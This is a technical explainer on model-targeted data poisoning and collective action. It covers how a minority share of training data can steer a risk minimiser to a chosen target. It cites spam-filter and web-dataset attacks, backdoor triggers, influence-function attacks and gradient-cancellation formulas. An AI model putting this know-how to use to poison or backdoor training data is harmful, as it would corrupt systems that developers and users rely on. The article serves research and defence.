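# Steering a learned model toward a chosen target by controlling a small share of its training data

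## The setting: a training set in which one party chooses a minority of the data

Data poisoning is the deliberate choice of training examples to change what a machine learning system learns. The person doing it supplies some of the data but does not alter the learning program or the finished model. Other people supply the rest of the data, and the system trains on all of it. Most research treats this person as an attacker, but *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies much the same problem for platform users who coordinate what they submit. Here, "agent" means either an attacker or such a group of users. In one precise version of the problem, the agent has a target model, and the question is whether any choice of the agent's data makes training end at or near it.

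Spam filters are the usual example because they have to retrain on mail that strangers send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied a popular filter called SpamBayes in an organisation that retrains it about once a week on everyone's incoming mail. An outsider can add messages to the training set by sending them, and can write anything in the body, but cannot control the headers, change other people's mail, or keep the messages from being labelled as spam. Even under these restrictions, adding 101 messages full of dictionary words to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter associate everyday words with spam. It then misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

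*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who tried to manipulate Gmail's training labels by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In datasets scraped from the web, an attacker can change the content itself. LAION-400M indexes some 400 million captioned images by their web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain in the index can choose what its links return. According to work cited in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, such purchases could have given an adversary control of 0.01% of a collection like this, or about 40,000 images.

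### The learner and its loss

A model here is a list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a data point z, which is usually an input together with its correct answer. A risk minimiser is a learner that picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over its training data. If P is the distribution of that data, it picks

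θ(P) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from P.

Linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines fit this description, and most of the theory is about them. SpamBayes does not quite fit, because it computes a score for each word from counts.

In the simplest case, the data are numbers and the model is a single number θ that should be close to them. If the loss on a data point z is ½(θ − z)², the average loss is a parabola in θ whose lowest point is the mean of the data. The gradient of the loss on one point is its slope, θ − z. The average gradient over the data is θ minus the mean, which is zero only at the minimum. With many parameters, the average gradient is a vector pointing in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. It is also zero at a minimum if the loss is smooth and the parameters are unconstrained.

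Whether a small gradient means the minimum is nearby depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In one variable, the graph is cup-shaped or straight, so descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. But a convex function can have many minimisers or none. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − θ) in one variable, is zero for every θ above 1, so all those values are minimisers. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ grows and never reaches a minimum.

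Strong convexity rules out both. A loss is strongly convex with constant μ if, at any point on its graph, a parabola of curvature μ can touch the graph there and stay on or below it everywhere else. The slope then increases by at least μ per unit of distance, so the loss has exactly one minimum. If the slope at θ is g, that minimum is at most |g|/μ from θ.

Strong convexity is easy to obtain. Garrigos and Gower (2023) prove in their *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that a function is μ-strongly convex exactly when it equals a convex function plus (μ/2)‖θ‖², so adding that penalty to any convex loss makes it strongly convex. Practitioners often add the penalty anyway, as ridge or Tikhonov regularisation. Without it, strong convexity can depend on the data. Least-squares regression, for example, is strongly convex only if the inputs determine every parameter.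 When two features are always proportional, the loss is constant in some direction and μ is zero. The penalty applies at every data point, so it adds the same curvature whatever data the agent supplies.

Smoothness is a limit from the other side. A loss is smooth with constant β if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The usual formula, as in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018), is

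‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

In one variable, a β-smooth curve has no kinks and bends no more sharply than a parabola of curvature β. The hinge loss is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at θ = 1. The logistic loss is smooth with β = ¼, but its curvature approaches zero far from the origin, so it is not strongly convex without a penalty. The squared loss ½(θ − z)² has curvature 1 everywhere, so μ = β = 1. Smoothness does not imply convexity, since the sine curve is smooth with β = 1 but has infinitely many valleys.

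### The controlled share

Call the source of all the data the agent does not control the clean distribution, P0, and the distribution of the points the agent supplies the chosen data, P′. If the agent supplies a fraction α of the whole training set, the learner trains on the mixture

P = (1 − α)P0 + αP′.

A training point drawn at random comes from the agent with probability α, the controlled share. The clean model θ0 is the one the learner would produce from P0 alone, and the target model θ* is the one the agent wants it to produce. The agent succeeds if θ(P) is close to θ*. In the one-parameter example, the learned parameter is (1 − α) times the clean mean plus α times the mean of the chosen data. To move it from 0 to 1, an agent with a 1% share therefore needs points that average 100.

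α limits how many points the agent controls, but not how much each one can influence the model. Nelson and colleagues note that in the spam experiment, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the messages, but in one variant they contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original dataset.

Many papers report a different number. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, start with n clean points and let the attacker add εn more, so ε is the ratio of added to clean data. The conversion is

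α = ε/(1 + ε), and in the other direction ε = α/(1 − α).

A 3% ratio of the agent's data to clean data gives the agent about 2.9% of the training set, and a 10% ratio gives it 9.1%. At ε = 1, the agent controls half the training set. The difference between ratio and share hardly matters for small budgets, but it can mislead for large ones. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) observes that some published attacks on neural networks reduce accuracy noticeably only when ε is above 100%, which makes the clean data the minority.

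Adding points also differs from replacing them. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) let the attacker only add points, reasoning that changing or deleting existing records usually requires administrative access. In Hardt and colleagues' model, each member of a collective replaces their own record with an edited version, so the training set stays the same size and α is the fraction of people taking part. If the replaced records are a random sample, the remaining records still follow P0 and the mixture formula holds unchanged. An agent who could choose which clean records to delete would have more power than the formula allows for, because the remaining records would no longer follow P0.

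Lu and colleagues tested the random version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and reported the results in their reply to reviewers, the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*. At ε = 3%, adding points lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 22.97 percentage points, and replacing points lowered it by 23.10. The difference was also small for two neural networks (6.10 against 6.35, and 9.55 against 9.62). Deleting the most useful clean points would presumably do more damage, but they did not test that.

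### What the agent knows

Theoretical work usually assumes that the attacker knows a lot. Suya and colleagues assume full knowledge of the clean data, the model family and the training procedure, including the loss. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the test set as well. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker even knows the parameter values at every step of training.

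Hardly anyone claims it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, call this assumption generally unrealistic, but add that an attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source, and that the assumption yields a worst case. Koh and colleagues argue from the defender's side that a system able to withstand a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

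That reasoning suits a defender, who errs on the side of caution by overestimating the agent. But a group of users who overestimate what they know may act and get nothing for it. Hardt and colleagues suggest that members pool their records to estimate properties of P0, and the estimates improve as the group grows. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) assumes by default that the collective sees only its own members' data, and aims for guarantees that the collective can compute from that data.

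### What the agent wants

Most poisoning research starts with a harm and looks for the data that causes as much of it as possible. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy, as the dictionary spam does. Other attacks target a single input. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends spam full of a rival's company and product names so that the rival's bid will land in the spam folder. A subpopulation attack falls between these two and raises the error rate for a defined group of inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model behave normally until an input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger, and then give the attacker's answer. Surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sort these attacks into availability attacks, which make a model less useful overall, and integrity attacks, which implant a specific behaviour.

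Suya and colleagues call attacks of this kind objective-driven, and contrast them with model-targeted poisoning, in which the agent first chooses θ* and then looks for data that produces it. (In most of the literature, "targeted" on its own refers to attacks on particular inputs.) Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, give an example with 4,601 emails and a logistic regression filter. Their fictitious attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is informative. Mei and Zhu made a copy of the data with the frequency of "credit" set to zero in every email, trained on the copy, and used the resulting weights as θ*. This target gives "credit" no weight and otherwise resembles the clean model, and the attacker is not trying to lower accuracy.

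Suya and colleagues argue that the two-step approach is useful because one method for reaching a target serves any goal that a model can embody. The approach does not specify how to choose the target, so they use a heuristic from Koh and colleagues. Failure to reach a given target θ* also does not rule out achieving the underlying goal. Lu and colleagues conceded to their reviewers that an agent with too small a share of the data to reach θ* might still cause a similar drop in accuracy through a different model.

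### Where the model comes from

Statisticians studied this kind of mixture before researchers worried about attackers. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when a known fraction of the observations comes from some unknown contaminating distribution. (Huber wrote the fraction as ε, but it is a share of the whole and corresponds to α.) The contamination represented gross errors, not data that someone had chosen for a purpose. Huber looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance, and found one that treats observations near the estimate as the mean does but caps the influence of distant ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's paper as the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures.

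Biggio and colleagues studied training data corrupted by an adversary instead of by errors. They trained support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, on 100 examples to distinguish between pairs of handwritten digits. They then gave one image the wrong label and shifted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the error, updating the classifier after each step. In the runs they show, adding this one image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image with unmodified pixels raised it much less.

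Mei and Zhu introduced the target model, defining the attacker's loss as the distance ‖θ − θ*‖ between the learned and desired parameters. They took the idea from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs a training set that will teach the student a chosen θ*. Their attacker could make small changes to every email in the training set, with a penalty on the total size of the changes. The experiment therefore did not restrict the attacker to a share of the data. Later work by Koh and colleagues, and by Suya and colleagues, combined target models with a count of added points.

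Hardt and colleagues had in mind freelancers on gig platforms and others whose livelihood depends on a firm's algorithm. They call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members of a collective are pursuing legitimate interests with their own data, and in the same passage they say that their analysis of risk minimisers resembles model-targeted attacks. The resemblance is close because, whatever the collective's motive, the firm trains on (1 − α)P0 + αP′, the collective picks P′, and success is the negative of the distance to θ*. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the mixture to several groups, each with its own rule for editing data. The data that any one group does not control then includes what the others have chosen.

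## Measuring success as distance to the target model

When the learner is a risk minimiser, Hardt and colleagues score the agent's success as

S = −‖θ̂ − θ*‖,

where θ̂ is the model that training on the mixture actually produces. The minus sign makes larger scores better. The best possible score is zero, which the agent gets only if training ends exactly at θ*. An agent who supplies nothing unusual leaves the clean model in place and scores −‖θ0 − θ*‖. The critical share for a given score is the smallest α at which some choice of data reaches it.

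The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's length. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the coordinates. Any norm will do if it stays the same throughout the analysis, because a score of zero means an exact match with the target in all of them. Nonzero scores depend on the norm. With d parameters, the ℓ1 distance can be up to √d times the Euclidean distance, or 28 times for a classifier with one weight for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Nonzero scores also depend on units. If a length is recorded in metres instead of centimetres, its weight must be 100 times larger to give the same predictions, so a distance of 0.5 means little without the scale of the parameters.

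Some results show only that the agent can bring the model as close to the target as it likes. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study users who jointly train a shared model. They count a user's attack as successful if, for any Euclidean distance above zero, some dataset brings the shared model within that distance of the target.

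### Comparing losses instead of parameters

Suya and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of a different measure, the loss-based distance:

D(θ1, θ2) = the maximum of ℓ(θ1; x, y) − ℓ(θ2; x, y) over all possible points (x, y).

The distance D(θ̂, θ*) is the largest amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's on any input and label, whether or not that point occurs in the data. If D(θ̂, θ*) is 0.01, the trained model's loss is never more than 0.01 above the target's. Because D covers every possible input, a single bizarre one can make it large.

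The order of the two models matters, because D is the largest amount, over all points, by which the first model's loss exceeds the second's. For example, a support vector machine might have one weight, inputs between −1 and 1, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθx). With weight 0, the loss is 1 everywhere. With weight 3, it is 0 on points that the model classifies correctly by a good margin, and 4 on the worst mistake, x = 1 with label −1. So D(0, 3) = 1 − 0 = 1, but D(3, 0) = 4 − 1 = 3. D is negative if the first model has a lower loss on every point. No dataset would then make a risk minimiser without a penalty term choose the second model, so the distance to a target that such training can produce is never negative.

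For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues prove that closeness in loss implies closeness in parameters. Suppose that both weight vectors have ℓ1 norm at most r. If D(θ1, θ2) ≤ t, then

‖θ1 − θ2‖₁ ≤ r·t.

The proof needs only one test point, with label −1 and each input coordinate equal to 1/r where θ1 has the larger weight and −1/r elsewhere. Both models' scores on this point lie between −1 and 1, so both losses lie on the sloping part of the hinge. The losses therefore differ by exactly ‖θ1 − θ2‖₁/r, which cannot exceed t.

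In the other direction, if no input coordinate exceeds q in absolute value, two models at ℓ1 distance s have a loss-based distance of at most q·s. Together the bounds give D(θ2, θ1) ≤ r·q·D(θ1, θ2), which limits the asymmetry. In the example with weights 0 and 3, r is 3 and q is 1, and all three bounds hold with equality.

The strength of this guarantee depends on t. If t is below 1, the trained model gives the same label as the target wherever the target's score is larger than t in size, because a different label would give a hinge loss of at least 1. At t = 2 the theorem guarantees nothing new, since two vectors of norm at most r are never more than 2r apart. Suya and colleagues ran their attack on support vector machines until D fell to 0.01 on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, but stopped at 2.0 on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images. The Dogfish results were still fairly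 close to what they wanted, with a target of 67.2% accuracy leading to a trained model with 71.7%, but the theorem does not explain this experimental finding.

For logistic regression, the distance D could only be estimated, because the difference between two logistic losses can have several peaks and a search may miss the highest one. The true distance may therefore be larger than the estimate.

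### Where the measures disagree

Three small examples show how poorly these measures can reflect a model's behavior. In each, the input is a single number between −1 and 1, and for the classifiers the label is the sign of the score.

| Pair of models | Euclidean distance | Loss-based distance, each way | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifiers with weights 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.01 | Opposite labels |
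| Logistic classifiers with weights 1 and 10 | 9 | 0.51 and 8.69 | Same labels |
| A two-neuron network and a copy with the neurons swapped | 3.16 | 0 and 0 | Identical |

The classifiers with weights 0.01 and −0.01 are close by both measures, yet they assign opposite labels to every input except zero. At x = 1, one gives the positive class a probability of 50.25% and the other 49.75%. An agent who wanted one model and got the other has lost almost nothing if the platform uses the probabilities, but has failed completely if it uses only the labels.

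Two linear models can differ in their score on an input x by at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ times the length of x, so their labels can differ only where the target's score is smaller in magnitude than this bound. A small parameter distance is therefore good evidence of success only when the target's scores are well away from zero.

Models with weights 1 and 10 always predict the same label, but with different confidence. At x = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 99.995%. Most of the loss-based distance between them comes from points with the wrong label, where the larger weight makes the model confidently wrong. An agent who cares only about predicted labels would accept any positive weight here, so a single θ* is a much narrower target than the agent's actual goal.

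The network in the last row computes 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x). One neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, and the other has −1 and 3. Swapping the two neurons changes every parameter but not the function. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such orderings, a number with 158 digits. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that a user's preferred model is arguably ill-defined for a neural network if it means a particular list of parameters. They mention that the functions could be compared instead. They also suggest training only the last layer, which turns the problem back into linear regression or classification.

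### Measuring behaviour directly

An agent who wants to lower accuracy could measure it directly. Parameter distance is a bad substitute, as Lu and colleagues found with a logistic regression model on MNIST. An existing poisoning attack with a 2.9% share moved the parameters by 2.45 times the length of the original parameter vector and lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points. Overwriting the parameters directly, in a direction chosen to do harm, moved them by 0.5 times that length and lowered accuracy by 22.55 points. The result was similar for a convolutional network, where poisoning lowered accuracy by 1.11 points with a relative change of 0.74, and overwriting lowered it by 24.78 points with a change of 0.5.

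Lu and colleagues also measured how much harm an agent can do without reaching its target. One of their targets for the same logistic regression model lowers accuracy by 70.87 points. Their lower bound implies that an agent must control at least about 22% of the training data to produce this target exactly. With a 9.1% share, their attack lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, or 90% of the target's effect.

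Suya and colleagues saw something similar when they compared their attack with the earlier one by Koh and colleagues. For a support vector machine that tells the digits 1 and 7 apart, they chose a target model with an error rate of about 10%. Each attack added 5,458 points, 30% of the resulting training set, and left the model with 90.2% accuracy. Accuracy therefore didn't distinguish the attacks, but only Suya and colleagues' attack moved the model steadily closer to the target, in both loss-based and Euclidean distance.

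Some goals call for measuring the model's behaviour instead of its distance to a target. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker flips training labels and succeeds if the classifier gives one chosen test point the wanted label, regardless of its other predictions. Hardt and colleagues also measure behaviour in their work on classification. A collective that wants to plant a signal, such as a hidden watermark, measures how often the classifier gives the desired label to records that carry the signal. If the collective wants the classifier to ignore a feature, it measures how often the prediction stays the same without that feature.

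They also allow a utility function u, which assigns a value to every model, and measure success as the gain u(θ̂) − u(θ0). For convex u, a theorem in the next section bounds the share of training data the agent must control to achieve a given gain. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the target is a policy, a rule for choosing actions or responses. With such a target, the agent can compare policies instead of parameters.

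Theorists still tend to use distance, largely because it is easier to work with. Accuracy changes in jumps as individual predictions flip, so it has no useful gradient. For this reason, Koh and colleagues replaced the error rate with a continuous loss in their direct attacks. Parameter distance changes smoothly, and under strong convexity the average gradient at θ* bounds it.

### Choosing a target and then reaching it

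Koh and colleagues split the problem in two because the direct version is hard to solve. An attacker who wants to maximise the test loss can affect it only through the trained parameters, which are a complicated function of the data. Each change to the data requires retraining the model. The combined problem is also generally not convex, and gradient methods can get stuck in poor solutions.

The problem is much easier if the attacker already knows which parameters θ* it wants. Instead of retraining the model to test the effect of its data, the attacker can write down the condition for θ* to minimize the training loss and look for data that satisfies it. The clean data contributes a fixed vector to that condition, so the attacker computes it only once. Koh and colleagues call the wanted parameters "decoy parameters" and use fast heuristics to find them before searching for the data.

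Fixing the target also helps explain why an attack failed. Lu and colleagues saw that existing poisoning attacks achieved little compared with direct overwriting, but they could not tell whether the attacks were badly optimised or no data could have done better. For a given target θ*, they could calculate, without running an attack, the minimum share of training data needed to reach it.

The drawback is that the agent has to express its real goal through the choice of θ*. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker does not generally know which parameters would be both effective and possible to produce. Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-feature dataset on which ordinary logistic regression makes no mistakes. They drew a grid of target models that all get every test point wrong. These targets are equally good as attacks on accuracy, but some require controlling a much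 larger share of the training data than others.

As a remedy, they suggest defining a set of acceptable models and counting the attack as a success if any of them is reachable. This matches the agent's goal much better, but one of their reviewers pointed out that it may be computationally infeasible if the set is too ambitious.

In experiments, researchers mostly choose targets by rule of thumb. For the Adult dataset, Suya and colleagues grouped the records into 20 clusters and picked three in which the clean model correctly classified every low-income person in the test set. Their targets labelled all of these people as high-income. For the image datasets, they aimed for overall error rates between 5% and 30%. Lu and colleagues mostly made targets by corrupting the clean model's parameters, capping the relative change. Farhadkhani and colleagues used a model that classifies every handwritten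 digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0.

Choosing a target and reaching it are not really independent steps in this work, because what the data could achieve influenced what the attacker aimed for. Suya and colleagues' convergence bound is better for targets with a low loss on the clean data, so they modified Koh and colleagues' heuristic to produce such targets. Lu and colleagues found that a looser cap gave more harmful targets, which also required control of a larger share of the training data. For a collective, using a single θ* or a single utility function also assumes that the members already agree on what they want.

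### The poisoning distance of a test point

Distance can also serve to predict how hard a goal is before anyone attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, consider an attacker who wants one test image x to get a particular wrong label y′. They suggest that this is harder the further the clean model is from the nearest model that gives x that label. Finding the nearest such model is difficult, so they take a single gradient step from the clean model towards the wrong label and ask how large the step has to be. The poisoning distance is

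δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model θ0 − η∇ℓ(θ0; x, y′) labels x as y′.

A binary search finds δ without any poisoning. Computing δ for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds for one image and one clean network. Despite its name, δ is a step size, and the parameters move a distance of δ times the length of the gradient. A different direction might lead to a closer model.

To test it, Xu and colleagues attacked an image network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images but could not change their labels. From each class, the researchers chose the 50 test images that clean networks classified correctly most consistently during training and the 50 that they classified correctly least consistently. They ran eight attacks for each wrong label on each image, 72,000 in total.

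For each true class, they then compared the wrong label that was hardest to induce with the one that was easiest. If δ works, it should be larger for the hardest label, and it was in eight of the ten classes. For ships, the average δ was 0.119 for the hardest label, where 67% of attacks succeeded, and 0.085 for the easiest, where 93% did. The exceptions were cats and horses. Nearly all the attacks on cats succeeded, so there was little to predict. That doesn't explain the result for horses, where success rates differed substantially, at 69% for the hardest label and 87% for the easiest. Yet δ was clearly smaller for the hardest label, at 0.106 compared with 0.137.

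Even where the averages were in the right order, they usually differed by less than the standard deviation among individual images, which was typically 0.03 to 0.04. So δ is better at ranking groups than at predicting the outcome for one image. Within groups of images that were similarly easy or hard for clean networks, sorting by δ still separated high success rates from low ones better than sorting by the networks' consistency. The evidence for δ comes from one attack on one dataset, and Xu and colleagues describe δ's predictions as occasionally inaccurate.

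## How a minority share moves the minimum: cancelling the average gradient

A risk minimiser ends up at parameters where the average gradient of its training data is zero, provided the loss is differentiable and the parameters are unconstrained. The average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the gradient at any parameters θ is

g_P(θ) = (1 − α) g_P0(θ) + α g_P′(θ).

Here g_P0(θ) is the average gradient over the clean distribution, and g_P′(θ) is the average over the chosen data. The agent controls only the second term, so its data affect the model only through that vector.

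For example, mean estimation with the squared loss has μ = β = 1. As before, the clean mean is 0 and the target is 1. The clean gradient at θ is therefore θ, and the gradient on chosen data with mean m is θ − m.

### The pull at the clean model

The clean model θ0 minimises the clean loss, so the clean gradient is zero there. The mixture's gradient at θ0 is therefore α g_P′(θ0), which comes entirely from the agent's data. Even a tiny share of chosen data moves the model, unless the gradient of that data is also zero at θ0.

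Strong convexity limits how far the model moves. If the average loss over the mixture is strongly convex with constant μ, then its gradients at θ0 and at the trained model θ̂ satisfy

(g_P(θ0) − g_P(θ̂)) · (θ0 − θ̂) ≥ μ‖θ0 − θ̂‖².

The gradient at θ̂ is zero, so the left side is at most ‖g_P(θ0)‖ times ‖θ0 − θ̂‖, using Euclidean lengths. Dividing both sides by μ‖θ0 − θ̂‖ gives the sensitivity bound:

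‖θ̂ − θ0‖ ≤ (α/μ)‖g_P′(θ0)‖.

In the mean example, the right side is α|m|, which is exactly how far the mean moves. The bound holds for any share and does not require smoothness. If the average loss is also β-smooth, the norm of the gradient at θ0 is at most β‖θ̂ − θ0‖, so the model must move by at least (α/β)‖g_P′(θ0)‖.

The constant μ describes the mixture's loss, so it depends partly on the data the agent supplies. A penalty term guarantees some curvature, but the clean data can also guarantee it without one. If the average loss on the clean data is strongly convex with constant μ0 and the loss on the chosen data is convex, the mixture's loss is strongly convex with constant at least (1 − α)μ0, so the agent can reduce the clean data's contribution to the curvature but cannot cancel it.

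For some models, the bound limits every possible agent. One example is logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a penalty with μ = 0.01. Apart from the penalty, the gradient on one data point is the input multiplied by the error in the predicted probability, so its length is at most 1. The penalty adds μθ0, which also has length at most 1 because it exactly balances the average gradient of the clean data at the clean model. An agent with a 1% share can therefore move the parameters by at most (0.01/0.01) × 2 = 2, whatever data it supplies. There is no such limit with the squared loss and unlimited values.

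*The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) gives a bound of the same form for deleting a single training point. Removing one of n points moves the minimiser by at most 2/(μn) times the length of the largest gradient of any training point, evaluated at the minimiser. Here 1/n corresponds to α.

### Influence functions

The sensitivity bound limits the distance but leaves the direction open. To find the direction, suppose that the chosen data stay fixed and the share grows slowly from zero. Let H be the Hessian of the average clean loss at θ0, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. When the model moves by a small step δ, the clean gradient grows from zero to about Hδ. The model stops where this balances the agent's pull, so Hδ + α g_P′(θ0) ≈ 0, and

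θ̂ − θ0 ≈ −α H⁻¹ g_P′(θ0).

The influence function of a single data point z, −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ0; z), is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight in the training data. According to Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Hampel introduced it to robust statistics in 1974, and Jaeckel had described the same idea in 1972 as the "infinitesimal jackknife". For the mean, the influence of z is z − θ0, which grows without limit as z moves away. A single extreme observation can therefore badly distort an average, which is why Huber's estimator caps the influence of distant observations.

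Because of the factor H⁻¹, two gradients of equal length can move the model by very different distances. The model moves much further in a direction where the clean loss is almost flat than in one where it curves steeply. In the flat direction, the parameters must change a lot before the clean data's gradient is large enough to cancel the added gradient.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to larger machine learning models. Inverting H directly takes too much computation when there are many parameters, so they used techniques that only need products of H with a vector. They also used influence functions to build an attack. They trained the image network Inception to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 training images. All but its last layer was frozen, which makes training equivalent to logistic regression. For each test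 image that the model classified correctly, they computed how changing a training image's pixels would affect the loss on the test image. They changed the pixels slightly in the direction that would most increase this loss, retrained, and repeated this up to 100 times.

Changing one training image, about 0.06% of the data, flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images (57%). The change was so small that the altered image had the same 8-bit representation as the original. Altering two images flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang observed that the attack tended to push training images in directions where the rest of the data varied little, as expected from the factor H⁻¹. Ambiguous or mislabelled images worked best because the model had a high loss on them and hence a large gradient.

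An agent can move a model noticeably before its average performance on clean data suffers much. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the losses are analytic near θ0 (equal to their own power series) and the clean loss curves upward in every direction there, the model shifts by −αH⁻¹g_P′(θ0) plus terms of order α². The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to α². In the mean example, chosen data at 10 with a 1% share shift the model by 0.1 and raise the clean loss by 0.005. Doubling the share doubles the shift to 0.2 and quadruples the rise to 0.02.

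Both laws assume that the chosen data stay the same as the share changes. An agent that instead places its points at 1/α moves the mean by 1, however small α is.

The quadratic law also failed in Halder and colleagues' own language-model experiments. They trained models with various shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. The relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a power of the corrupted share, but the exponent was not an integer and varied with model size and training time. They prove that a non-integer exponent can arise when the data have rare extreme values and the learner truncates them at a level that depends on the poisoned share. They suggest that stopping training after a finite time has a similar effect in real language models, but call this a modelling hypothesis.

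### Why influence functions are only a local approximation

An influence function uses the gradient and curvature at the clean model. As the share grows, the model moves away from θ0 and the gradients change. The chosen data also add curvature that the clean Hessian H leaves out.

Least-squares regression with one weight shows how much that curvature can matter. Suppose every clean point has input 1 and label 0, so the clean model is θ0 = 0. The agent's points have input 10 and label 10, which a weight of 1 fits perfectly. Their gradient at θ0 is −100, so the influence function predicts that a 1% share will move the weight by 0.01 × 100 = 1. The weight actually moves to 0.50, because the loss on the agent's points has a curvature of 100 and its gradient shrinks quickly as the weight approaches 1. At a 10% share, the prediction is 10 and the true weight is 0.92. Mean estimation has no such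 error because every point has the same curvature.

Koh, Ang and colleagues measured the error when data is removed rather than added. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups of similar points that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training set. Influence functions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. Removing points also removes their curvature, so the remaining data resist changes to the model's parameters less than H implies. When points are added, the error tends to go the other way, as in the regression example, so an agent that relied on influence functions would tend to overestimate what its data could do.

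A better approximation, the Newton step, uses the Hessian of the changed dataset instead of the original one. It is exact for quadratic losses such as least squares, and Koh, Ang and colleagues found that it was also accurate on most of their logistic regression datasets. But it requires another matrix inversion for each new group of points.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show that influence functions can be inaccurate even for a single point in a large dataset if the model has about as many parameters as training points, or more. A single point can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. Their correction for logistic regression divides each point's influence by 1 − h, where h measures the point's share of the curvature along its own input, so the estimated effect doubles when h = 0.5. In one test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image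 to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. Ordinary influence functions tended to understate the effect, and the rescaled version was much closer.

The method also needs second derivatives, which the hinge loss of a support vector machine lacks at its kink. When Koh and Liang set the derivatives there to zero, the method greatly overestimated the effect of removing points. They then computed influence with a smooth approximation of the hinge, and the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

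Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, because their Hessians can have flat or downward-curving directions and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average, the highest-ranked training examples were relevant to the model's output, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

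### Cancelling the clean gradient at the target

An agent with a particular target does not have to predict where its data will lead. It can work backwards from θ*. For θ* to minimise the loss on the mixture, the average gradient there must be zero:

(1 − α) g_P0(θ*) + α g_P′(θ*) = 0.

Rearranging gives g_P′(θ*) = −((1 − α)/α) g_P0(θ*). The chosen data's average gradient must point in the opposite direction to the clean data's and be (1 − α)/α times as long. This factor is 99 for a 1% share, 9 for a 10% share and 1 for a 50% share. The equation is exact, however far θ* is from the clean model.

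In the mean example, the clean gradient at the target is 1, so an agent with a 1% share needs a gradient of −99 there. The agent's gradient at the target is 1 − m, where m is the mean of its points, so its points must average 100. At θ = 0 these points pull the model upward with strength 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the clean data do not pull. At θ = 0.5 the agent's pull is 0.995 and the clean data pull back with 0.495. At θ = 1 both pulls are 0.99 and cancel, so the learner stops there.

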